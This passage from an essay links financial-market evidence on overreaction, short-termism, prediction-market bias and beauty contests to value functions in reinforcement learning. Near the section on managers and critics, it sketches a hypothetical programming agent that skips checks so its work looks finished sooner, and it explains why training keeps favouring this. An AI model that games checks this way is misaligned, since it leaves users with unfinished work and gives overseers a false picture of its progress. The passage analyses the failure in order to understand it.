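Long-maturity prices moved too much almost everywhere. The exceptions were options on the NASDAQ index and default insurance on JP Morgan, where the ratio did not differ significantly from 1. The excess in Treasury bonds was statistically significant but small. Because these are ratios of variances, a ratio of 2.2 means the price swings were about 1.5 times as wide as they should have been, far less than Shiller's figures.

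The result could still come from a wrong model of payoffs. Giglio and Kelly tried three alternatives. Adding a third source of variation to the variance-swap model left the ratio at 2.2. Simulated payoffs that followed nonlinear rules never produced a ratio above 1.5. Payoffs whose shocks fade unusually slowly could produce ratios of nearly 3 or more, but adding one or two sources of variation brought these back to about 1. The same change did not bring the ratio back to about 1 in the real data.

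Giglio and Kelly (2018) also tested whether a trader could profit from the supposed errors. The trader bought long-maturity variance swaps that looked cheap relative to the short ones, sold those that looked expensive, and hedged with the other maturities. Before trading costs, the average Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its standard deviation) was about 1.3. In simulated markets where every price was correct and only the trader's model was wrong, the same strategy earned nothing. Trading costs of 2% eliminated the gains from one-month trades, but three- and six-month trades still had ratios between 0.5 and 0.6. Such costs may explain why the errors persist. The profits might also be a reward for a risk the model omits. In the journal version, Giglio and Kelly describe the pattern as "difficult to reconcile" with standard models instead of "irreconcilable".

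One possible cause is *extrapolation*, in which investors read too much into recent conditions. In an example that Giglio and Kelly give, investors believe that the long-run average has itself moved a fraction θ of the way toward the current level. The price of a claim n months ahead then responds to x with weight

(1 − θ)ρⁿ + θ

where the correct weight is ρⁿ. With ρ = 0.8 and θ = 0.1, the weight at one month is 0.82 instead of 0.80, an error nobody would notice. At 12 months it is 0.16 instead of 0.07, and at 24 months 0.10 instead of 0.005. A small mistake about the long run therefore has almost no effect on near-term prices and dominates distant ones.

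A high variance ratio indicates that prices did not follow the one-step rule, under which investors value every claim by their own forecast of its price a month later. If investors followed that rule but got ρ wrong, long-maturity prices would still follow powers of the wrong ρ, and the ratio would be 1. When the ratio is high, either traders did not value long claims by later prices, or they forecast those prices badly. A TD learner whose estimates have converged to the solution of the Bellman equation does neither, though one that is still learning may forecast badly.

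Two-year variance swap prices also moved too much. A rational bubble cannot explain this, because every variance swap expires on a known day.

### Exaggerated beliefs about the long run

Surveys provide more direct evidence of what people expected. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) used stock analysts' earnings forecasts for S&P 500 companies. Some covered the next year or two, while others gave average growth over the next three to five years.

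Poor returns tended to follow high forecasts of long-term growth. Long-term forecasts explained about 25% of the variation in returns over the following five years, compared with about 3% for forecasts of the next year's growth. When analysts raised their long-term forecasts, actual growth tended to fall short of the new figure. Bordalo and colleagues infer that good news makes investors too optimistic about the long run, which inflates prices until growth disappoints. This explanation doesn't require discount rates to change.

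Analysts' growth forecasts still had predictive power after controlling for the price-dividend ratio, which they should not have had if analysts had simply inferred them from share prices. Researchers also disagree about which forecast horizon matters for predicting returns. De la O and Myers argued for expectations of short-term real earnings growth, but Bordalo and colleagues reply that short-term forecasts lose their predictive power once long-term forecasts are included. They also suspect that the apparent role of inflation expectations reflects one episode, the high inflation of the 1970s and the strong returns that followed. However, their own sample is not large, because its 409 monthly observations cover fewer than eight separate five-year periods.

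For bonds, Daniele d'Arienzo reported in 2020 that forecasts of long-term interest rates overreact to news more than forecasts of short-term rates do. This fits the pattern in shares, though the small variance ratio for Treasury bonds suggests that overreaction has a modest effect on their prices.

Investors may also exaggerate how long a change in discount rates will last. *Excess Persistence in Return Expectations* (Gandhi, Gormsen and Lazarus, 2023) compares people's implied return forecasts for a future period with the forecasts they make when that period begins. A forecaster who predicts a return of 3% over the next six months and 7% over the next twelve is implicitly predicting 4% for the second six months. Six months later, her new six-month forecast shows whether she still expects 4%.

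Gandhi and colleagues applied this test to two American surveys and to expectations inferred from options on 20 stock indices. When the implied forecast was one percentage point higher, the later forecast was higher by only 0.88 points in the options data, 0.68 in a survey of professional forecasters and 0.63 in a survey of finance executives. People understood that expected returns would fall back after a crisis but underestimated how quickly. The surveys are useful because, unlike the inference from options, they don't require an assumption about risk premiums.

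A high expected return means a heavy discount on later dividends, so this error pushes prices too low in a crisis. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that it accounts for nearly half of the fall in share prices in the 2008 financial crisis and nearly all of the fall at the start of the Covid pandemic, but only a tenth of the variation in the price-dividend ratio overall. Changing discount rates and mistaken beliefs are compatible explanations, since investors can misjudge how long a genuine change in discount rates will last.

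### Overreaction and neglect

In these studies, long-run beliefs respond too strongly to current news, so prices are too high in good times and too low in bad times. Neglect of the distant future would produce quite a different pattern.

If a payoff is ten years away and the correct discount factor is 0.9 per year, news that raises the expected payoff by 100 should raise today's price by 35. A trader who neglects the future and uses a factor of 0.8 will raise the price by only 11. A trader who discounts correctly but overreacts to the news, raising the expected payoff by 200, will raise the price by 70. The overreacting trader also lowers the price too much after bad news, so that trader's price is right on average. The neglectful trader's price is always too low.

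Overreacting traders neglect the evidence that conditions tend to return to normal, but they give the distant payoff its full weight or more. Excess volatility is therefore weak support for the claim that speculative value learners neglect long-horizon consequences. If the only fault were a discount factor that was too low, news about distant payoffs would move prices too little. A market could still both overreact and discount too heavily, since a price can be too low on average and also swing too widely around that average.

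### The slope test for a value function

Shiller's comparison carries over to reinforcement learning, with V(s) in place of the price and the Monte Carlo return G in place of p*. One runs the agent from many states, records its estimate at the start and the return it actually receives, and fits a line:

G = a + bV(s) + error

If every V(s) is the correct expected return, then a = 0 and b = 1. A slope below 1 means that high estimates precede returns that are less impressive than the estimates implied, and low estimates precede returns that are less bad. The slope is

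b = correlation(V, G) × σ(G)/σ(V)

where σ is the standard deviation. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so whenever V varies more than G, in violation of the variance bound, the slope must be below 1. But a slope below 1 does not require a violation. This makes the slope test much more sensitive. Chance events can make G vary enormously between episodes, and then even a very poor value function will satisfy the bound.

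The slope calculated from Shiller's reported figures is about 0.07 for the Standard and Poor's index and 0.01 for the Dow. When prices were 100 above trend, the discounted value of later dividends was on average only about 7 higher for the Standard and Poor's index and 1 higher for the Dow. These slopes depend on the same disputed assumptions about trend as the rest of his results. The figures of 0.88, 0.68 and 0.63 from Gandhi and colleagues are also slopes of this kind, but they compare a forecast with a later forecast instead of the final outcome.

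The main objections to Shiller's test lose their force here. The designer sets γ, so a change in the discount rate cannot excuse a value function that fluctuates too much. The experimenter can also run thousands of episodes, whereas the stock market has only one history. A few precautions remain:

- The episodes must be new, because the learner may have memorised the outcomes of those it trained on.
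- The policy must stay fixed.
- Each episode must run to its end, or for long enough that later rewards have almost no weight. Otherwise the experimenter has to guess a final value, as Shiller did.
- States from the same episode share many of the same rewards, so they do not count as independent observations.

A slope below 1 can come from noise as well as from overreaction. If a learner adds random errors to the correct values, and the errors have the same variance as the values, the slope is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the learner reacts to everything twice as strongly as it should. Averaging the estimates of several separately trained learners helps distinguish the two, because it largely cancels independent errors but not a shared tendency to overreact. If the estimates vary but are unrelated to the outcome, the slope is close to 0.

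Neglect can raise or lower the slope, depending on which states one compares. In the earlier corridor example, the objective uses γ = 0.9 but the learner behaves as if it were 0.8. Suppose the reward at the exit is sometimes 1 and sometimes 2, and the agent can see which. From S1 the correct values are 0.81 and 1.62, and the learner's estimates are 0.64 and 1.28. The slope is 0.81/0.64, or 1.27, because the learner responds too weakly to the size of a distant reward.

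With the reward fixed at 1, the estimates for the three squares are 0.64, 0.8 and 1, while the actual returns are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Regressing returns on estimates across the squares gives a slope of about 0.53, which looks like overreaction, although the only error is excessive discounting. The learner exaggerates the difference between near and far states because it undervalues the far ones. A test for neglect should therefore run the regression separately for states at each distance from the reward and check whether the slope rises above 1 as the distance grows.

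## Short-termism: are distant payoffs underpriced?

Overreaction makes the price of a distant payoff swing too far in both directions. *Short-termism*, discounting distant payoffs more heavily than their timing and risk justify, would keep that price too low in good and bad years alike. To test for it, economists estimate the discount rate implied by prices and check whether it is higher than risk can explain, especially for distant payoffs.

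### What excess discounting does to a price

One way to write short-termism down is to put an extra factor x into the pricing rule:

P(t) = E[xδ(D(t+1) + P(t+1))]

The discount factor δ already includes fair compensation for waiting and for risk, so x, any extra factor that buyers apply, should be 1. If x is 0.95, buyers take an unjustified 5% off next year's dividend and resale price. Next year's buyers do the same, so the errors compound, and the value of a dividend k years away is multiplied by an extra xᵏ. A TD learner whose γ is too low makes the same mistake.

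The table shows what a payoff of 100 is worth today at an ordinary discount rate of 8.5% a year, with and without excess discounting.

| Payoff of 100 due in | No excess | 5% a year too much | 10% a year too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 44 | 26 | 15 |
| 30 years | 8.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

A payoff discounted 5% too much per year is priced at 60% of its correct value if it is ten years away, and at 21% if it is thirty years away. With 10% too much discounting per year, those figures fall to 35% and 4%.

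Alternatively, investors may discount only distant payoffs too heavily. Suppose they discount payoffs due within five years at 10% a year and later ones at 20% a year. They will pay 16 today for 100 due in ten years. In five years, when that payoff is only five years away, they will pay 62 for it. Anyone who foresees that price can earn 31% a year by buying now and selling then, and a buyer content with 10% would bid up to 39. Speculators who forecast well and can wait five years would therefore tend to remove this kind of short-termism, but not a constant x that they all share, because none of them would see a bargain.

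### Estimates from company shares

Miles (1993) looked for both kinds in *Testing for Short Termism in the UK Stock Market*. He compared companies at a single date, using each company's share price, forecasts of its dividends over the next few years and of its share price at the end of that period, and government bond interest rates. He let the risk premium depend on the company's debt and its *beta*, which measures how strongly the share moves with the market. He then found the x that best fit all the prices together.

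The working-paper version of *Testing for short termism in the UK stock market* used data on 477 British companies to estimate x, the extra factor by which investors discount cash flows for each year of delay, in each year from 1980 to 1988. The estimate was close to 1 at the start of the decade and nearer 0.90 from 1983 on. At 0.90, investors undervalue a cash flow five years away by about 41%. When Miles let the discount rate differ by horizon, cash flows more than five years away were discounted at about twice the rate of nearer ones.

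In *The Short Long*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Davies (2011) applied the constant-x test to 624 British and American companies and concluded that investors discount future cash flows by 5 to 10% a year too much. But their results vary widely over time. The estimate of x is 1.001 for 1985–94, which means no short-termism, and 0.938 for 1995–2004. The simple average of the 20 yearly estimates is 0.99. Nine of those years show significant short-termism, eight of them in the second decade. Haldane and Davies read this as a rising trend, but a difference between two decades is weak evidence of a trend.

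Short-termism is also a surprising finding for the second decade, because that decade includes the dot-com boom, when investors paid enormous prices for technology companies that had never made a profit. The test gives information technology an x of 0.89 then, among the lowest of the seven sectors. That would mean investors gave too little weight to the sector's distant profits, which few people would say was the problem with technology share prices in 1999.

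The main difficulty is that x and the risk premium have nearly the same effect in the formula. At an ordinary rate of 8.5%, an x of 0.95 means that buyers can expect to earn about 14% a year, and an x of 0.90 means 21%. Such returns may mean that investors discount too much, or that they demand more compensation for risk than the model allows. Miles acknowledged the second explanation, but replied that the premium would have to rise steeply with delay, roughly doubling the discount rate on distant cash flows, and that this is hard to reconcile with sensible attitudes to risk.

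Miles's estimates give some reason to doubt the risk model, however. Once he allowed for short-termism, companies with higher betas appeared to need *lower* returns, the reverse of the standard theory. He pointed out that this could happen if shares protect their owners against inflation. The model also assumes that information available in 1984 does not predict investors' later forecast errors, but this information explained about 14% of the variation in the model's errors. A formal test rejected the assumption, although Miles thought the resulting bias was small.

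He had a better answer to the suggestion that British shares had a lucky decade. Share prices in his sample grew by about 17% a year from 1980 to 1989 but by only 8% a year from 1987 to 1989. If luck explained the result, the estimates would show strong short-termism in 1980 but not in 1987, and they show the opposite.

The Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, raised a weaker objection in *Are financial markets 'short-termist'?* It said Haldane assumed that savers require the same interest rate over all periods. The speech's introductory example does assume this, but the statistical model takes a different risk-free rate for each maturity from the bond market. For the model, the objection applies only to the risk premium, which is held constant. Cuthbertson, Hayes and Nitzsche (1997) used a different method that let the premium vary over time, and still found short-termism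 in British shares.

Haldane and Davies looked only five years ahead, which is a more serious limitation for the question of long horizons. Later payoffs enter their analysis only through the share price at the end of the fifth year. The figures for ten and thirty years in the table above, like similar ones in the speech, extrapolate from an error measured over a much shorter span. Learning how markets treat payoffs decades away requires a payoff whose date is known.

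### Customers who have already been born

Births make the timing of some future demand predictable. If many children are born this year, manufacturers of school buses will face higher demand in about six years, and anyone can know this now. DellaVigna and Pollet (2007), in *Demographics and Industry Returns*, used this fact to study when share prices respond to such predictable changes in demand.

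They predicted demand in 48 American industries, from toys and bicycles to nursing homes, by combining population forecasts with surveys of what people buy at different ages, using only information available at the time. These predictions helped forecast profits. In the 20 industries most sensitive to age structure, an extra percentage point of predicted demand growth raised companies' return on equity by 1.5 to 3 percentage points when the growth arrived.

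If investors used that news promptly, share prices would already reflect it, and it could not predict later returns. Predicted demand growth over the next five years had no significant effect on returns, but predicted growth five to ten years ahead did. Each additional percentage point of annual growth in that later period was associated with an abnormal return of 5 to 10 percentage points in the following year. The effect was strongest for demand four to eight years away.

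We would expect this if investors look about five years ahead and notice a change in demand only when it falls within that period. DellaVigna and Pollet point out that five years was also the longest horizon of analysts' earnings forecasts. A portfolio that bought the industries with good distant prospects and sold those with bad ones earned about 6% a year from 1974 to 2003, after adjusting for market risk.

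DellaVigna and Pollet consider several other explanations:

- An unmeasured risk might explain the returns, but it would have to be related to demand five to ten years away and not to nearer demand.
- Fund managers may be unable to wait for slow investments, but the strategy paid well within a single year.
- Investors may ignore all slow-moving figures, but then near-term demographic changes should predict returns too.

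The evidence is still fragile. Populations change slowly, so 30 years of data contain only a few large waves of births. The result is only marginally significant after allowing for shocks common to all industries in a year. The portfolio earned about 4% a year over the longer period from 1939 to 2003, and 2.7% across all 48 industries from 1974. Neither return was significantly different from zero.

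Investors in this study give too little weight to distant news, whether good or bad. They underprice an industry that will gain customers in eight years and overprice one that will lose them, so the average share need not be too cheap. In the slope test for value functions, this error would appear as a slope above 1 for distant outcomes.

There is evidence that investors overreact when they think about the long run, and DellaVigna and Pollet's model shows how they can also neglect information about it. Investors in the model forecast profits correctly up to some horizon. Beyond it, they combine a fixed average with an extrapolation of their near-term forecasts. Suppose profitability averages 10%, investors correctly expect 14% over the next few years, and birth figures imply 8% in year eight. With equal weights on the average and the extrapolation, investors will expect 12% in year eight.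 They have put too much weight on present conditions and none on the births. A learning algorithm could make the same mistake if the features it uses to describe a state left out the one that matters later.

### Rents that begin in a hundred years

Economists have used British and Singaporean homes to test for rational bubbles, and also to measure how much buyers value rent in the distant future. Some of these homes are *freeholds*, which the buyer owns outright, and others are *leaseholds*, which the buyer owns for a fixed term, often 99 to 999 years. Leasehold buyers pay for almost all of the lease at the start, so the difference in price between a freehold and a 100-year leasehold on an identical home is the present value of all the rent from year 100 onward.

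If rents grow at rate g and buyers discount them at rate r, the lease should sell for less than the freehold by a fraction

e^(−(r − g)T)

where T is the length of the lease. Housing has historically returned 7 to 9% a year after inflation, while rents have grown by about 0.5%. Even with a cautious r of 6.5% and an optimistic g of 2%, a 100-year lease should be only 1% cheaper. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, found that it was 10 to 15% cheaper. Leases of 125 to 150 years sold for 5 to 8% less than freeholds.

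A gap of 10 to 15% implies that r − g is only about 2%. If buyers added an excess discount of 5% a year, the gap would shrink to less than 0.1%, too small to detect. Taken at face value, these buyers give the distant future more weight than average housing returns would suggest.

No one who buys a flat today will collect rent in year 101. If the price gap is genuine, today's price reflects the value of those rents through a chain of resales spanning a century. Most home buyers also want somewhere to live, so they are not pure speculators, but living in the flat does not make the rents after year 100 worth anything to them.

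Giglio and colleagues checked whether leasehold homes were worse than freehold homes. Those with the same observable features rented for similar amounts and took similar times to sell. Freeholds and leases of more than 700 years also cost the same, which suggests that buyers do not dislike leases as such.

*Rates of discount past* (Silva and Szumilo, 2026), a recent replication, weakens the case. It repeated the British analysis with public records for the same years and found the same basic relationship between lease length and price. But the relationship vanished when the replication compared homes within the same building or controlled for the original length of the lease. Those checks had made no difference in the original study. The price gap may therefore come partly from differences between buildings, so the 2% figure is not reliable on its own.

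Two other studies avoid some of these problems. Bracke (2017), in *The Time Value of Housing*, used older sales, including many from before leaseholders gained the right to extend in 1993. The discount rate, net of rent growth, was lower for longer leases, falling to about 3% a year at 100 years. Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2025), in *Dynamics of the long term housing yield*, studied thousands of British leases that owners extended by 90 years or more. They estimate a long-term housing yield, which corresponds to r − g, of about 5% before the 2008 financial crisis, falling to 2.7% by 2024.

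The difference between a 2% and a 5% discount rate is large over a century. At 5%, rents after year 100 make up 0.7% of a freehold's value. The level of very long-run discount rates therefore remains in dispute, but all of these estimates are below the 6.5% or more that average housing returns would imply. Short-termism predicts that discount rates rise with delay, and none of the studies reports such a rise.

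Share prices do not allow such a clean comparison, but they are also hard to reconcile with severe short-termism. High share prices in 2026 rest partly on profits from artificial intelligence that investors do not expect for years. If those investors discounted by 5% a year too much, they would have to overestimate a profit ten years away by about two-thirds to arrive at the correct price. That could happen, since people do become too optimistic about new technologies, so high prices are only weak evidence that investors discount correctly. They still count against the idea that investors will not pay for distant profits.

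### When a company neglects the future and its investors do not

Companies can underinvest in long projects even if share prices are right. Cancer research is a good place to look for this, because the length of a trial depends heavily on how long patients live. To show that a drug extends life, a company must usually wait until enough patients have died. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) gives the example of a trial for advanced prostate cancer that took 3 years and one for early-stage prostate cancer that took 18 years.

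They counted the cancer trials that a large registry recorded from 1973 to 2011, grouping them by the patients' stage of disease.

| Stage | Trials |
|---|---|
| Recurrent | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | 11,923 |
| Regional | 10,404 |
| Localized | 6,083 |
| Prevention | 523 |

About 10% of patients with metastatic cancer survive for five years, compared with about 70% of those with localized cancer. Research declines as the wait for results grows, but short-termism may not be the reason. Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, and anyone would prefer a faster project if all else were equal.

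Budish and colleagues therefore looked at cancers for which regulators accept a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier measurement that stands in for survival. For these cancers, longer survival was not associated with less research, which suggests that the delay itself discourages trials. They also found that long delays reduced privately funded research significantly more than publicly funded research. All six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. They estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer delays.

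This is the strongest evidence that private decisions neglect distant benefits, but it does not show that anyone discounts the future too much. In the United States a patent lasts 20 years, and drug companies usually file when they discover a compound. If testing begins at once, a 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial leaves 2. Even a perfectly patient company would prefer the 3-year trial. Budish and colleagues argue that patents and short-termism reinforce each other, and say their results cannot separate the two.

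For a learning algorithm, the patent explanation corresponds to a reward that omits part of what the designer wants. The learner may then value distant rewards perfectly and still ignore the patients, so a better value function would not help.

Managers' incentives can also lead a company to neglect the future. In a 1989 model by the economist Jeremy Stein, managers sacrifice later profits to raise current earnings even though investors are never fooled. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

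A manager can raise this year's earnings by b, for instance by postponing maintenance, and will lose b + b²/20 of later earnings as a result. The company is worse off by b²/20. Investors cannot see b. They take high earnings as a sign of lasting profitability, so the share price rises by 2 for every 1 of earnings above what they would expect from an average company. The manager gives a weight of 0.2 to today's share price and 0.8 to the company's long-run value. If investors expect a boost of b̂, the manager chooses b to maximise

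0.2 × 2(b − b̂) − 0.8 × b²/20

The manager's best choice is b = 5, whatever investors expect. Investors can work this out, so they subtract 5 from reported earnings and allow for the 1.25 that the company wastes, which makes the share price correct. But if the manager stopped boosting earnings, investors would still subtract 5 and the price would fall by 10. The manager would be better off with a binding promise never to boost earnings, but investors have no way to check that the manager is keeping it.

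Surveys suggest that managers do behave like this. Haldane and Davies describe one, published in 2005, in which Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked 401 executives about their financial reporting. More than three-quarters said they would give up economic value to smooth earnings, and that they would do so to satisfy investors. These answers are evidence of the pressure managers feel, but they are poor evidence that the market misprices anything, since the managers in Stein's model would give the same answers.

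Scholars disagree about how much short-termism harms whole economies. The economist Steven Kaplan has argued that critics had been warning about American short-termism since around 1980, so if they had been right, profits should have suffered by the 2010s. Instead, profits were close to record highs. Mark Roe, a legal scholar, has added that American companies were spending more on research and that the stock market placed very high values on technology companies whose profits lay far in the future. These arguments are evidence against a severe, economy-wide effect, but there could still be serious neglect in particular fields, because even a large number of missing cancer trials would barely affect total profits.

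In an AI agent, the policy can have the manager's role. Many agents learn a policy alongside a value function, the *critic*, which evaluates the policy's actions. In the simplest arrangement, training makes an action more likely when r + γV(s′) exceeds V(s). The policy's training therefore depends on a valuation made just after the action, much as the manager's pay depends on this year's share price.

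Suppose a programming agent can skip some checks to make its work look finished sooner, and the critic's only input is how the work looks. With enough experience, the critic will learn how often finished-looking work fails later and lower its estimate for all such work. Its estimates will then be right on average, but careful work that still looks unfinished will get a lower estimate than it deserves, so training will continue to favour skipping the checks. The slope test would not detect this error, because it covers only the states the policy reaches, not the actions the policy gave up.

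The problem goes away if the critic's input includes which checks the agent skipped, or if training uses the Monte Carlo return, which counts later failures directly against the action that caused them. Similarly, the manager in Stein's model stops boosting earnings if investors can see the boost or if the manager cares only about long-run value. An agent can therefore neglect distant consequences even when its value function has no average error, if its training relies on early valuations and the critic's input omits some of what the agent did.

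### Money tied up in a distant bet

Prices on distant events can also be wrong without short-sighted investors or self-interested managers. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, and observers read the price as the event's probability. Traders' money is tied up until the event is decided or they sell. If the exchange pays no interest, a long wait costs them the interest they could have earned elsewhere.

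Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, worked out what this does to prices. In their model traders hold each contract to the end. Let p be the price, q a trader's own estimate of the probability, and b the factor by which the trader's money must grow to make the wait worthwhile. Buying the contract costs p and pays 1 with probability q, so it is attractive only if q > pb. Betting against the event costs 1 − p and is attractive only if 1 − q > (1 − p)b. A trader whose estimate satisfies

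1 − (1 − p)b < q < pb

will do neither.

Suppose everybody knows that an event to be decided in two years has a 95% chance of happening. Traders want to earn 20% over the two years, or about 9.5% a year, so b = 1.2. They will pay no more than 0.95/1.2 = 0.79 for the contract. They will bet against it only if the opposing contract costs less than 0.05/1.2 = 0.04, which means a price above 0.96. At any price between 0.79 and 0.96, nobody trades. If the price is 0.85, everyone can see that it is too low, but nobody corrects it because buying would earn only 12% on average over the two years.

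This example explains why a wrong price can last. The pull toward 50% appears when traders disagree. At a price of 0.80 with b = 1.1, traders stay out if they believe the probability is between 0.78 and 0.88. That range extends 0.08 above the price but only 0.02 below it, because buyers have to lock up 0.80 per contract and their opponents only 0.20. If beliefs cluster around a single peak somewhat above the price, the wait deters more buyers than opponents, and the price falls. At a price of 0.20, the asymmetry reverses and the price rises, so contracts on likely events become too cheap and those on unlikely events too expensive.

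A higher discount rate lowers a share's price. In a prediction market, two opposing contracts together always pay 1 and their prices must add up to 1, so discounting cannot lower both prices. Instead, it moves them toward 0.5. The market price then understates the probability of a likely distant event and overstates that of an unlikely one, even if the traders' beliefs are accurate.

Page and Clemen tested the prediction on 1,787 markets with more than 500,000 transactions. Prices were fairly accurate when little time remained but showed the predicted bias for events further away. Only traders with relatively low discount rates could profit from the bias, which helps explain why it persisted. Exchanges can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open positions.

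Newer exchanges show similar errors, though not always for this reason. Across 353 million trades on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, prices in political markets tended to be too close to 50%. Cheap contracts on Kalshi also won far less often than their buyers needed to break even. But in Kalshi's sports markets, prices matched outcomes well in the middle of a contract's life and poorly in its last ten minutes, when the cost of tying up money is close to zero. Some of the compression toward 50% must therefore have other causes, and economists have proposed several, including limited budgets and a tendency to overrate small probabilities. To separate these from the cost of tying up money, researchers would want many markets that last several years, and few of those have been decided yet.

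A single TD learner has no equivalent of this cost. It can keep an estimate about step 1,000 indefinitely without giving up any other estimate. A similar cost could arise in a learning system whose parts bet against each other with limited budgets, because a part that bets on a distant outcome cannot use the same money to bet on anything sooner.

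## Beauty contests: what happens when traders forecast each other

A single forecaster who looks one step ahead can arrive at the full long-run value. But a trader who plans to resell has to forecast the forecasts of other people, who may have different information or beliefs.

Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average preference of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, knowing that they are doing the same. Keynes thought investors had reached "the third degree", at which they try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. He added that professionals can play this game among themselves, without a gullible public.

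In the newspaper competition, any six faces can win if enough readers expect them to. But a share eventually pays dividends whatever traders think of it, so its price in a *beauty contest* doesn't depend only on what traders expect of each other. The important question is how strongly the dividends still influence the price when many rounds of trading come before they are paid.

### How private knowledge drops out of the price

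Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, worked this out for traders who share the same starting beliefs but have different information. Everyone sees the same public signal y about the final payoff θ. Each trader also sees a private signal x, with errors unrelated to anyone else's. The *precision* of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the public signal has precision A and the private one B, a trader's best estimate of the payoff is

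(Ay + Bx)/(A + B)

Suppose A and B are equal, a published report values a share at 100, and the true payoff is 60. In a large crowd the private errors cancel, so the private signals average 60 and the traders' estimates average 80.

Now suppose each trader has to guess the average estimate instead of the payoff. A trader whose private signal is 60 knows that the others gave half their weight to the report's figure of 100 and half to private signals she cannot see. Her best guess is that those signals average 80, the same as her own estimate of the payoff, so she guesses 90. If the traders have to guess the average of these guesses, her guess rises to 95.

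After k rounds of this, the true payoff has a weight of

[B/(A + B)]ᵏ

and the public signal takes the rest. With equal precision, the weight on the payoff halves each round.

| Rounds | Weight on the true payoff | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 80 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 90 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 95 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99.96 |

In a market where people buy only to resell, each trading date before the payoff adds a round of traders forecasting each other. Ten dates before the payoff, the price almost exactly matches the public report, although the traders could work out the true payoff by pooling what they know. More precise private signals slow this shift toward the public report but do not stop it. If private signals are nine times as precise as the public report, the payoff's weight in the price is 0.35 after ten rounds and 0.005 after fifty.

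The traders neglect their private knowledge about the distant payoff and give far too much weight to the public report, which is also evidence about that payoff. Prices therefore err in the same direction as the report does, too high when it is too optimistic and too low when it is too pessimistic. If the reports are right on average across many shares, so are the prices.

The slope test would still detect the problem. If the report stays at 100 while the true payoff varies, the price after two rounds moves by 1 when the payoff moves by 4, so the slope is 4. After ten rounds, the slope is about 1,000. Neglect is expected to produce a slope that rises above 1 with distance. This pattern is the reverse of the overreaction in studies of excess volatility, although this kind of market would overreact to errors in public news.

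### Learning from prices and waiting for the payoff

The formula assumes that traders learn nothing from the price, but a high price suggests that other people have good private news. Allen and colleagues therefore built a fuller model in which each generation of traders buys at one date, sells at the next, and can see all past prices. Random changes in the asset's supply prevent anyone from inferring the payoff directly from the price.

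The bias remains but is weaker. At every date before the last, the price is on average further from the true payoff than the traders' average estimate is. The price approaches the payoff gradually, which would look like *momentum*, the tendency of shares that have risen in recent months to keep rising. The formula above is exact only in the limit of extreme risk aversion, where traders act so cautiously that prices reveal nothing, so the 99.96 in the table is an extreme case. As risk aversion falls towards zero, traders bet so heavily on their private signals that the price reveals the payoff and the bias disappears.

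Allen and colleagues also compared traders who must sell early with traders who stay for the payoff, in a market with two trading dates and very noisy supply. With the numbers above, the first price averages 90 when traders sell after one date. When they stay, the price averages 80 on both dates, so the extra error comes entirely from selling before the payoff. This comparison applies only to a limiting case, and simulations of currency markets by the economists Philippe Bacchetta and Eric van Wincoop suggest that the traders' horizon may make little difference to prices.

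### How the right to resell raises a price

Traders can also have the same information and interpret it differently. Harrison and Kreps showed that the price can then exceed what anyone would pay to keep the share forever. *Understanding Speculative Bubbles* (Werner, 2026) gives a simpler example. A share pays either 0 or 1 each period, and the discount factor is 0.9. Trader A thinks the payout tends to change from one period to the next, while Trader B thinks it tends to stay the same.

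| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dividend next period, according to A | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a dividend next period, according to B | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Value to A if held forever | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Value to B if held forever | 4.09 | 4.91 |
| Market price | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Suppose that the price after a dividend starts at 4.91, the most anyone would pay to hold the share forever. After a period without a dividend, A can buy the share, wait for a dividend and sell to B. That plan is worth 5.15 to A, more than the 4.66 from holding the share forever. If A will pay 5.15 at such times, B can plan to sell to A, which makes the share worth 5.64 to B after a dividend. Each increase raises the price the other trader will pay, until the price after a dividend reaches 6.75.

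That figure is the value of a share that pays a dividend with probability 3/4 in every period forever. Both traders think dividends come only half the time in the long run, which would make the share worth about 4.5. But whatever happened last period, one of them thinks the chance of a dividend next period is 3/4, and that trader buys. The price reflects a series of optimistic short-term forecasts rather than the long-run forecast on which both traders agree.

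Werner defines the *long-run optimist* as the trader who puts the highest value on holding the share forever, and the *short-run optimist* as the trader who puts the highest value on the next dividend plus the resale price. The short-run optimist buys the share. Werner proves that if no trader is certain to remain the long-run optimist, the price must exceed what any trader thinks holding the share forever is worth. This can also happen when the long-run optimist never changes, as in Harrison and Kreps's original example. In that example, one group always values the dividends more highly, but the other group buys after a period without a dividend because it gives a higher probability to a dividend in the next period.

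This kind of speculation can only raise prices, because traders can buy and hold but cannot sell short. Traders therefore overprice claims on the future rather than neglect them.

Learning can remove the premium. QuantEcon's *Speculative Behavior with Bayesian Learning* presents a 1996 model by Stephen Morris in which traders revise their beliefs as dividends arrive. Two traders both start out thinking that a dividend has a 1/2 chance each period, and both value the share at 1.50, but one reacts more strongly to early evidence. After one dividend, she puts the chance at 3/4 and the other trader puts it at 2/3. After one period without a dividend, their estimates are 1/4 and 1/3. Each can foresee times when the other will be more optimistic, so the price starts at 1.60. As evidence accumulates, their estimates converge and the premium fades. Werner notes that the premium can last indefinitely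 if the traders' starting beliefs rule out the truth.

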